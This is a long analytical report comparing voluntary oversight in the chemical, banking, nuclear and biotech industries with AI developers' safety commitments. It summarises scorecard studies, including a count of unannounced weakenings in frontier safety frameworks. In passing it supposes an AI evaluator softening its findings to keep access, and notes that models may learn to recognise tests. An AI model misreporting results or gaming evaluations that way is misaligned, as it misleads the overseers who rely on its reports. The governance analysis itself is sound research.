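Companies in other industries have operated under voluntary oversight for decades, watched by competitors, shareholders and regulators, and with far more money at stake than an experimenter could offer. Chemical makers, investment banks, nuclear power companies and biotechnology firms all accepted rules or inspections beyond what the law required. Their overseers had very different powers to act when compliance became expensive.

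### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most Americans did not distinguish between them. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, accidents, workers' health and relations with neighbours. Members had to adopt it or leave the association.

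The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could use less paper in its offices and meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one, so each company could decide how much to spend on compliance.

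King and Lenox tested the programme with reports on toxic releases that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

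Firms that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to join, as were large firms, well-known firms and those that made little besides chemicals. Members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch. A stricter analysis, which in effect compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left, found no significant difference, but too few firms joined or left for this to be a strong test. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among firms outside the programme.

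A dirty firm may improve slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme it joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this selection effect by finding reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes more attractive for the whole company, although nothing has changed at its plant in Louisiana. Changes in pollution at the Louisiana plant are then better evidence of the effect of membership.

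Based on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. The earlier version of the study, which covered fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per worker in most of its analyses and an increase of 7–9% in some. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found an average benefit.

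The method assumes that pressure on one plant does not affect pollution at another. If Dow learned cleaner techniques in New Jersey and used them in Louisiana, the estimates would make the programme look better than it was. If Dow moved dirty work from New Jersey to Louisiana, they would make it look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested the assumption statistically, but such tests can't rule out every violation.

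In the earlier example of ten AI developers, the firms that found compliance easy were the ones that volunteered. Responsible Care instead attracted firms with more to hide, because joining required little of them and offered some protection from blame. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, since a company could point to it after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Undemanding programmes may therefore attract the firms most in need of an excuse, and a long list of signatories is poor evidence that an industry is behaving well.

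Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the damage from routine pollution falls on other people. This would suggest that AI developers will keep voluntary promises to protect their models from theft more reliably than promises to check whether the models could help someone attack a third party.

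The association eventually tightened the programme. In 2002 an official told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005 every member needed certification by an independent third party. The industry took about sixteen years to go from promising good behaviour to letting outsiders check it, despite pressure from public emissions data and critical studies.

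### Investment banks

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated broker-dealers, the subsidiaries through which investment banks trade securities, but had no legal authority to supervise the banks' parent companies. The European Union then required financial groups to have a home regulator that supervised the whole group. European regulators threatened to ring-fence American broker-dealers that lacked one, according to Risk.net's *SEC capital rules proposals provoke heavy industry criticism*. In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise any large investment bank that agreed. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

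The banks had good reasons to volunteer. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) cites the European rules and looser requirements for capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A volunteer's broker-dealer could use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed. In return, the parent company opened its books to the SEC, kept enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured loans, and held capital of at least 10% of its assets, weighted by risk. Complying probably saved the banks money at first.

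Risk weighting made the 10% rule much weaker than it sounds. A bank with assets of 330 and capital of 10 has a leverage ratio of 33 to 1, roughly Bear Stearns's ratio before it collapsed. If the bank's average risk weight is 30%, its weighted assets are 99 and its capital ratio is just over 10%, so it passes. But a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. To bring leverage down to 25 to 1, the bank would have to sell almost a quarter of its assets or raise about a third more capital. Either step would have been expensive while mortgage securities were profitable.

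SEC staff never demanded anything of the kind, although they knew about the risks. Before Bear Stearns joined, they knew that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and exceeded the bank's own limits. They also knew that its leverage was high and that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities and worked so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. The inspector general's expert found no sign that staff had pressed the bank to raise capital before March 2008. Staff acted as if they had no mandate to do so while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10%.

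Bear Stearns was complying with the SEC's voluntary supervision programme when it failed. The SEC required it to hold $5 billion in liquid assets, and it had $21 billion in early March 2008. But the SEC's test assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral, and in the week of 10 March lenders refused to make even those loans. More than a year earlier, Bear Stearns had developed its own 60-day test that did not assume such loans would be available.

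The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, blamed the programme's design, saying in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the supervisors' authority. All five banks stayed until the crisis, so if he was right, the possibility of their leaving was enough to make supervisors timid. An AI evaluator may likewise soften a report to keep its access to a developer. Cox had a motive to blame the design, because doing so shifted some of the blame from his own agency to Congress, which had not given the SEC legal powers.

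The evidence against the programme is weaker than his verdict suggests. The inspector general did not claim that poor supervision had caused the collapse. The SEC division that ran the programme called the report fundamentally flawed. It complained that the inspector general had not interviewed its senior managers and that his expert had spent only three hours with its staff. Critics have often said that the 2004 rules let the banks borrow far more, but figures from the GAO, Congress's audit office, cast some doubt on that claim.

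| Bank | Assets per $1 of equity, 1998 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $34.50 | $23.40 | $26.20 |
| Lehman Brothers | $28.40 | $26.20 | $30.70 |
| Merrill Lynch | $30.90 | $21.60 | $31.90 |
| Morgan Stanley | $22.50 | $31.70 | $33.40 |

Three of the four banks had less leverage in 2006, two years after the new rules, than in 1998. Leverage then rose at all four in 2007, and the SEC did not stop it. Compulsory supervision did not always work well either. GAO also reports that the regulator of IndyMac, a mortgage lender that failed in 2008, rated it satisfactory despite years of concerns and was slow to act. Legal powers might have helped the SEC, but only if its staff had been willing to use them against profitable banks.

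The programme ended when it had no members left. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. On 21 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which placed them under its compulsory supervision. Both firms had joined the lighter, voluntary programme while money was easy to borrow, and accepted stricter supervision in a crisis, when it improved their access to the central bank's emergency lending and might reassure their creditors.

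### Nuclear power

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' position, since a second serious accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also required every reactor owner to help pay compensation after a major accident, wherever it happened.

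The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of inspectors, many of them staff from other utilities, to every plant every year or two. It keeps each plant's rating confidential but shares the ratings with the chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant faces colleagues whose companies he is putting at risk. The utilities' mutual insurance company also took INPO's judgement into account, so a poor rating could cost a utility money. A utility could in theory have left INPO, but it would have had to explain why to its insurer and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

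Compliance is sometimes very expensive. A utility that closes a reactor for repairs has to buy electricity elsewhere, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day or more. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the company ignored the criticism for years. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure became effective only after the regulator had acted.

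King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice given its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", concluded that INPO had been very successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His case is persuasive, but nobody can measure how much of the improvement came from INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite the same difficulty as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead.

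INPO also benefited because the utilities hardly competed. Most sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so a company lost no customers by telling another how to run a reactor safely. That changed starting in the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned market prices. Catherine Hausman compared reactors before and after these sales in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She found that safety did not get worse and improved on some measures.

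The nuclear power industry's record is among the best evidence in any industry that oversight can survive higher commercial stakes. It probably helped that safety was usually profitable. A reactor earns money only while it runs, and a plant with safety problems spends more time shut down. AI developers have a different incentive if the safest course is to delay a model's release.

Safety and profit came into conflict at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC wanted reactors of its type inspected for cracks by the end of the year, which would have meant shutting the plant down early. The owner asked to wait, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large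 part to spare the company money. The company later paid $28 million after admitting that employees had given the NRC false information. INPO membership, a shared reputation and a regulator with full legal powers did not prevent this, even though the extra running time was worth only a few weeks of electricity sales.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Scientists generally observed the pause. It lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier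 experiments. Few companies were doing this work yet, so the pause delayed some scientists' careers but hardly any products.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow them or risk losing it. Companies did not have to follow them, although many said they would. A few places went further. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone, including private firms.

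The precautions soon put some groups at a disadvantage in the race to make bacteria produce human insulin, which diabetics had until then got from pigs and cattle. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard used human genetic material, for which the guidelines demanded the highest level of containment. In September 1978 the team took its work to a British military laboratory, where the experiment failed because of contamination. Genentech, a Californian start-up, and its partners built the insulin gene from laboratory chemicals, which the rules treated more leniently, and they announced success that same month. Genentech broke no rule, but it gained a great deal from choosing the less restricted method. In 1977, university scientists in San Francisco racing to clone the rat insulin gene had used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work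 with an approved carrier.

Companies objected mainly to giving the NIH details that a rival might learn and to the guidelines' ten-litre limit on bacterial cultures, which made commercial production impossible without special permission. In 1980 the NIH set up a procedure that let companies register their work voluntarily with some protection for trade secrets, and it began approving larger volumes. That October, Genentech sold shares to the public at $35 each, and the price briefly reached $88 on the first day.

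By then the rules were much looser. The NIH began relaxing them in 1978, as experiments suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria survived badly outside the lab and that the early fears had been exaggerated. Commercial and scientific pressure also contributed to the change, but the absence of any known disaster in the following decades suggests that the NIH was largely right. Biotechnology companies therefore never had to choose for long between strict voluntary rules and a valuable product, so their compliance is weak evidence of what they would have done if the danger had turned out to be real.

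It is also uncertain how fully companies complied with the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, since the NIH had no power to inspect their laboratories. Two legal pressures probably encouraged compliance. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the guidelines to everyone, which gave companies a reason to show that no law was necessary. The bills failed, but a company that wanted to sell insulin still needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration, so it had reason to avoid antagonizing the agency.

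### Studies that compare many programmes

Scholars tend to write about successes and disasters, so individual cases are a poor guide to how voluntary programmes usually turn out. Jonathan Borck and Cary Coglianese reviewed the wider research in *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2009). The main difficulty in measuring a programme's effect is knowing what would have happened without it. Suppose members cut their pollution by 10% and non-members by 4%. The programme appears to have added 6 percentage points to members' cuts. If members had already planned to cut 9%, it added only 1 point. If instead the programme prompted non-members to improve, for example by drawing attention to them, the comparison would understate its effect.

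Researchers can estimate a programme's effect by looking at how firms were already changing before they joined, matching members with similar non-members, or using outside reasons for joining, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did. Their estimates can differ a good deal. In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies met the final target a year early. In 1999 Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon credited the programme with a substantial effect, but Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna later found that the reductions had mostly continued an earlier trend. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) surveyed such studies and reported that some found voluntary programmes quite effective, others found them ineffective and a few found them counterproductive. In 2008 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled the results of several studies and found that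 participants on average improved no more than non-participants.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies keep their promises, which is a more useful question for AI. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had committed to police themselves. Those plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

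Short and Toffel also found that plants kept their commitments more often if they had made them without an explicit threat of punishment. Such a threat may well produce more volunteers, as the regulatory-threat model predicts, but some of them will be companies that signed only to make the threat go away. An AI developer that signs a safety accord at the White House under political pressure may therefore be less reliable than one that made the same promise earlier on its own. The study can't show how much the threat itself matters, because companies that regulators threaten may differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

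Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Andrew King reached a similar view. He argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on campaigning groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. These programmes also use impartial checks, often by third parties, and give members a forum for changing the rules.

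### Conditions for cooperation

The four industries differed in how easily a company could leave voluntary oversight, whether one company's failure hurt the others, and what penalties or laws backed the oversight.

| Industry | Leaving | Shared reputation | Penalties | Law in the background | When compliance was expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Easy | Strong | None used | Ordinary pollution law | Members did no better than others on pollution |
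| Investment banks | Easy | Weak until the crisis | Loss of lighter capital rules | No power over parent companies | SEC staff did not ask for costly changes |
| Nuclear power | Very hard in practice | Very strong | Peer pressure, insurance, reports to the regulator | A regulator that could close a plant | Companies mostly complied, with serious lapses |
| Recombinant DNA | Easy for companies | Fairly strong | Loss of grants for universities only | Bills in Congress, drug approval | The NIH loosened the rules |

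Industries seem to start voluntary programmes to protect a shared reputation. Jennifer Nash, who compared the codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. But this motive did not make chemical companies cut pollution faster. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Lenox attributes this to free-riding, since the damage from failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry. A trade association can also repair a reputation by changing what people think of an industry without changing what the industry does.

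Nuclear power came closest to lasting success, and it was the only industry where leaving was hard, companies shared the consequences of one another's failures, penalties were real and the regulator was strong. Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. Short and Toffel's larger sample suggests that close attention from a regulator matters, and the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* argues that most firms' voluntary compliance with Responsible Care may depend on forcing a minority of free riders to comply. Penalizing a company that cheats can reassure the others that it isn't benefiting from their restraint.

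Rewards may also help sustain cooperation. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which companies with a clean certificate could in effect delay inspections and possible fines. The SEC's programme also offered a generous reward, and all five banks stayed for it, but they got it for joining, regardless of how prudent they were afterwards.

AI developers can leave most voluntary arrangements freely, as chemical companies and banks could. Their reputations are linked to some extent, as Anthropic acknowledged to its investors. No insurer or industry body can yet penalise a leading developer for a bad safety rating, as INPO and the utilities' insurer could penalise nuclear utilities. Compulsory annual audits in Illinois from 2028 would bring American developers a little closer to the nuclear utilities' position, although an audit is much weaker than the power to close a plant.

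### Where the comparison with AI fails

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry or even nuclear power. This should make it easier to notice when one stops cooperating, and each has more to gain from protecting the industry's reputation. But one company's withdrawal also matters more when there are only five or six leading firms, and the SEC's programme shows that an overseer with few members can still be lax. With so few developers, researchers will also struggle to find comparable non-members, so they may never estimate the effect of voluntary oversight in AI as well as they have for Responsible Care.

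AI developers also face more intense competition than nuclear utilities did when they built their ratings system. Most utilities had captive customers then, and the system was well established by the time they had to compete. AI developers are trying to build theirs while competing, when each lesson one shares about a model might help another catch up.

AI also changes much faster. An inspection every two years suits a reactor that will run for forty years with much the same design. Most of Anthropic's recent revenue came from models less than six months old, so an evaluator on INPO's schedule could miss several generations between visits. The SEC's liquidity test was out of date after four years, in a business that changed more slowly. An AI test can become useless within months if models learn to recognise it or gain a new ability that nobody thought to look for.

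Biologists began recombinant DNA research with strict rules and relaxed them as the evidence of danger weakened, which suited the companies. If AI systems instead become more dangerous as they become more capable, developers will have to accept tighter rules just as their products become more valuable. None of the four industries offers a clear example of companies doing that voluntarily.

Chemical companies had to report their toxic releases to the government whether or not they joined Responsible Care. King and Lenox used those public reports to find that members were not improving faster than non-members, and the industry association later strengthened the programme. Nobody keeps a comparable record of what AI developers do internally about safety, so researchers have had to judge them mainly by what the companies choose to publish.

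## Scored studies of AI companies' commitments

Several research groups have turned those published documents into scores, which are the nearest thing in AI to the chemical industry's toxic-release reports.

### Promises made to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased models from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

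In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. They searched for documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise in private and get no point for it.

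The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The table compares the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' safety association, with the other ten companies. The group averages are calculated from the scores that Wang and colleagues published.

| Commitment | Forum members | Other companies | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 88% | 92% |
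| Public reporting | 81% | 54% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% | 55% |
| Information sharing | 83% | 35% | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 44% | 10% | 23% |
| All 30 indicators | 74% | 41% | 53% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model. Wang and colleagues report an average score for protecting them of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The averages differ because Palantir, a data company, gets no marks in the first and full marks in the second. In the lower version, 11 of the 16 companies score zero. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, although at least one company had published enough to earn the point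 for each indicator.

The high score for marking AI-made content, by contrast, overstates compliance. Many companies passed because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Without the four indicators for marking content, the average across all companies falls from 53% to about 47%.

The leading developers scored highest, which is evidence against the simple claim that companies with the most money at stake comply least. Each of the six Forum members scored higher than all ten other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments. Some later signatories mostly build on other companies' models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them. Large developers also employ more people to write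 the kind of document that raises a score.

Comparing companies at one point in time also can't show how a single company changes as its commercial stakes rise. Suppose a leading developer's score falls from 80% to 70% as its revenue multiplies, while a smaller company's falls from 45% to 40%. A researcher who scored them only afterwards would find the richer company well ahead, although both scores had fallen. Wang and colleagues' evidence ends in December 2024, before most of the growth in AI revenue.

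All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic red-teamed for every risk listed in the commitments, and only they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let CAISI's predecessor test their models. Companies seem to have done the least burdensome things first, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how burdensome any of them were.

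### Twelve frameworks against a demanding standard

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had done so. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework.

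The researchers, all from the organisation SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped these into four equally weighted parts: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic, for example, got 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four parts, an average of 34%.

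Anthropic scored highest. OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard is deliberately ambitious, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic does only a third of what is reasonable. The "peer ceiling", which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, is a better guide to what is feasible. A framework that matched it would score 54%, three times the median, using only promises that some company had already made.

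The largest gaps are in commitments that would limit the people in charge. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model may go ahead. But the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which bears directly on the worry that evaluators soften their findings to keep access.

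The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Rankings also depend on what the scorer measures. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's document contained more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covered more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company can also score well for its written commitments and then not keep them. In 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document on its testing, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

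Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. For example, they compared the warning thresholds in Google DeepMind's frameworks for models that speed up AI research. The older version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and the newer one refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out.

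Such examples can't show how common it is for companies to weaken their commitments, and a score for one version of a policy soon becomes out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### How Zhu traces a commitment

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared the promises themselves across versions. He collected every public version he could retrieve of the twelve companies' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven companies had issued at least two versions, and he traced twelve revisions in detail.

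Zhu counted as a commitment any sentence in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether as firmly as "must" or as loosely as "may". For each commitment in the old version, he looked for the passage on the same subject in the new version and recorded whether the company had kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. He counted commitments in the new version that had no predecessor as additions.

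Zhu ignored changes of wording or numbering that left the obligation the same. He counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "we will update" with "we may update" is material. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, he counted it as weakened.

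He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation would learn about each material change. He called the change announced if they would, partly announced if the explanation named the type of commitment but not what had happened to it, and silent if the explanation did not identify the change at all. For example, a change would be partly announced if a company wrote that it had revised its rules on outside testing but did not say that the testing was now optional.

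The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

### The largest revision of Anthropic's policy

Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy to version 3.0. Anthropic kept nine without a material change, strengthened four, and weakened, removed or moved 56. It also added 26 new ones, for a total of 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of these changes, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 67% if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 31% if they don't (the lenient rate).

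The changes varied widely in importance. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training any model that needed stronger security than the company had in place, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 dropped this promise, and Anthropic explained the decision at length, so Zhu counted the change as announced. Anthropic had also promised a full assessment whenever a model became much more capable or six months of improvements had accumulated. It published the new schedule for risk reports but did not mention that it had removed the old trigger, so Zhu counted this change as partly announced. One silent change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its plans for security audits into a separate compliance document, in vaguer terms, and its explanation of the revision did not connect the earlier plans with that document.

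The rate gives each change the same weight, but the loss of the pause pledge, which Anthropic's explanation disclosed, matters more than most of the 27 changes it left out put together. To find those 27, a reader would have had to compare two long documents line by line. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five other revisions but not for this one, its largest.

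### What the twelve revisions have in common

The table gives Zhu's results for the eight revisions that companies explained in some way, then for xAI's four unexplained revisions. Leaving out additions, the last column gives the share of changed commitments that the company weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved |
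|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
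| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% | 78% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | – | – | – | – | – | 65% |

Across the eight revisions that companies explained, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The difference comes from 134 changes, about a third of the total, for which a company named the general area but didn't say what had changed. xAI has no silent revision rate because it gave no explanation, so a ranking of companies by this rate would leave out the least communicative one.

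One of OpenAI's unannounced changes directly concerns voluntary oversight. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI said it would continue to give outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version had only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes left this out. The list did include a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

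Long explanations did not help readers much, but itemised ones may have. The strict rate of silent changes was lower for companies that listed more separate changes, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Zhu traced one revision for which Anthropic published a redline. The redline marked all five material changes, but judged by Anthropic's written summaries alone, two of the five would count as silent on the strict reading.

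Zhu found nine framework files that companies had replaced without changing the version number, most with trivial edits. In March 2025, however, Meta deleted words from the scope of its framework so that it no longer covered models that match the frontier, only those that exceed it.

### Whether the promises became weaker

Of the 306 existing commitments that companies materially changed, they weakened, removed or relocated 230, or 75%. This percentage leaves out the many commitments that companies did not change. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and their frameworks became longer. If the new commitments count as changes, the share falls to about 48%.

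Whether that reduces protection depends on which commitments changed. A new commitment to publish a report does not make up for losing a commitment to stop training, but removing a badly designed threshold might do no harm. Zhu counts commitments without assessing their value, so the 75% is good evidence that companies loosened many of their written commitments and weaker evidence that their models became less safe.

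Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, the figures were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear how the commitment had changed. The test makes the evidence look stronger than it is because changes within one revision tend to resemble each other, but the difference had the same direction in seven of the eight revisions.

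### How reliable the count is

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made a first pass over 710 rows, one for each commitment. Zhu checked 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after sampling 45 of them and changing one. He then had Claude repeat the work three times and re-examined the 249 rows on which any repeat disagreed with him. Fresh copies of the model recoded those rows without seeing his answers, and he made the final decision wherever they differed.

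These checks lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but they lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The 64% is therefore fairly reliable, while the 30% depends on a fine judgment about how specific a company's explanation must be. Two other versions of Claude coded a sample of 50 rows and agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material. On whether a company had announced a change, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. All the coders followed rules that Zhu had written, and all were made by a company whose documents they were judging. Zhu has released the data so that others can repeat the coding.

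The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a company weakens three promises in one section and announces one of the changes. A coder who counts by promise finds that two of the three changes are silent, while one who counts by section, and treats a section as announced if the company announced any change in it, finds no silent changes. Zhu's strict rate falls from 64% to 49% when he counts by section. No one knows whether 64% is unusually high, because no one has measured the same thing for nuclear operators, banks or other companies that publish their own standards.

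### Scorecards over several years

Two regular scorecards track companies over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their main models from 0 to 100. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

AI companies' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40, partly because the method changed. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. If ten companies average 58 and three newcomers score 20 each, the overall average drops to about 49 even if no company has become less transparent. In 2025, xAI scored 14 and IBM scored 95.

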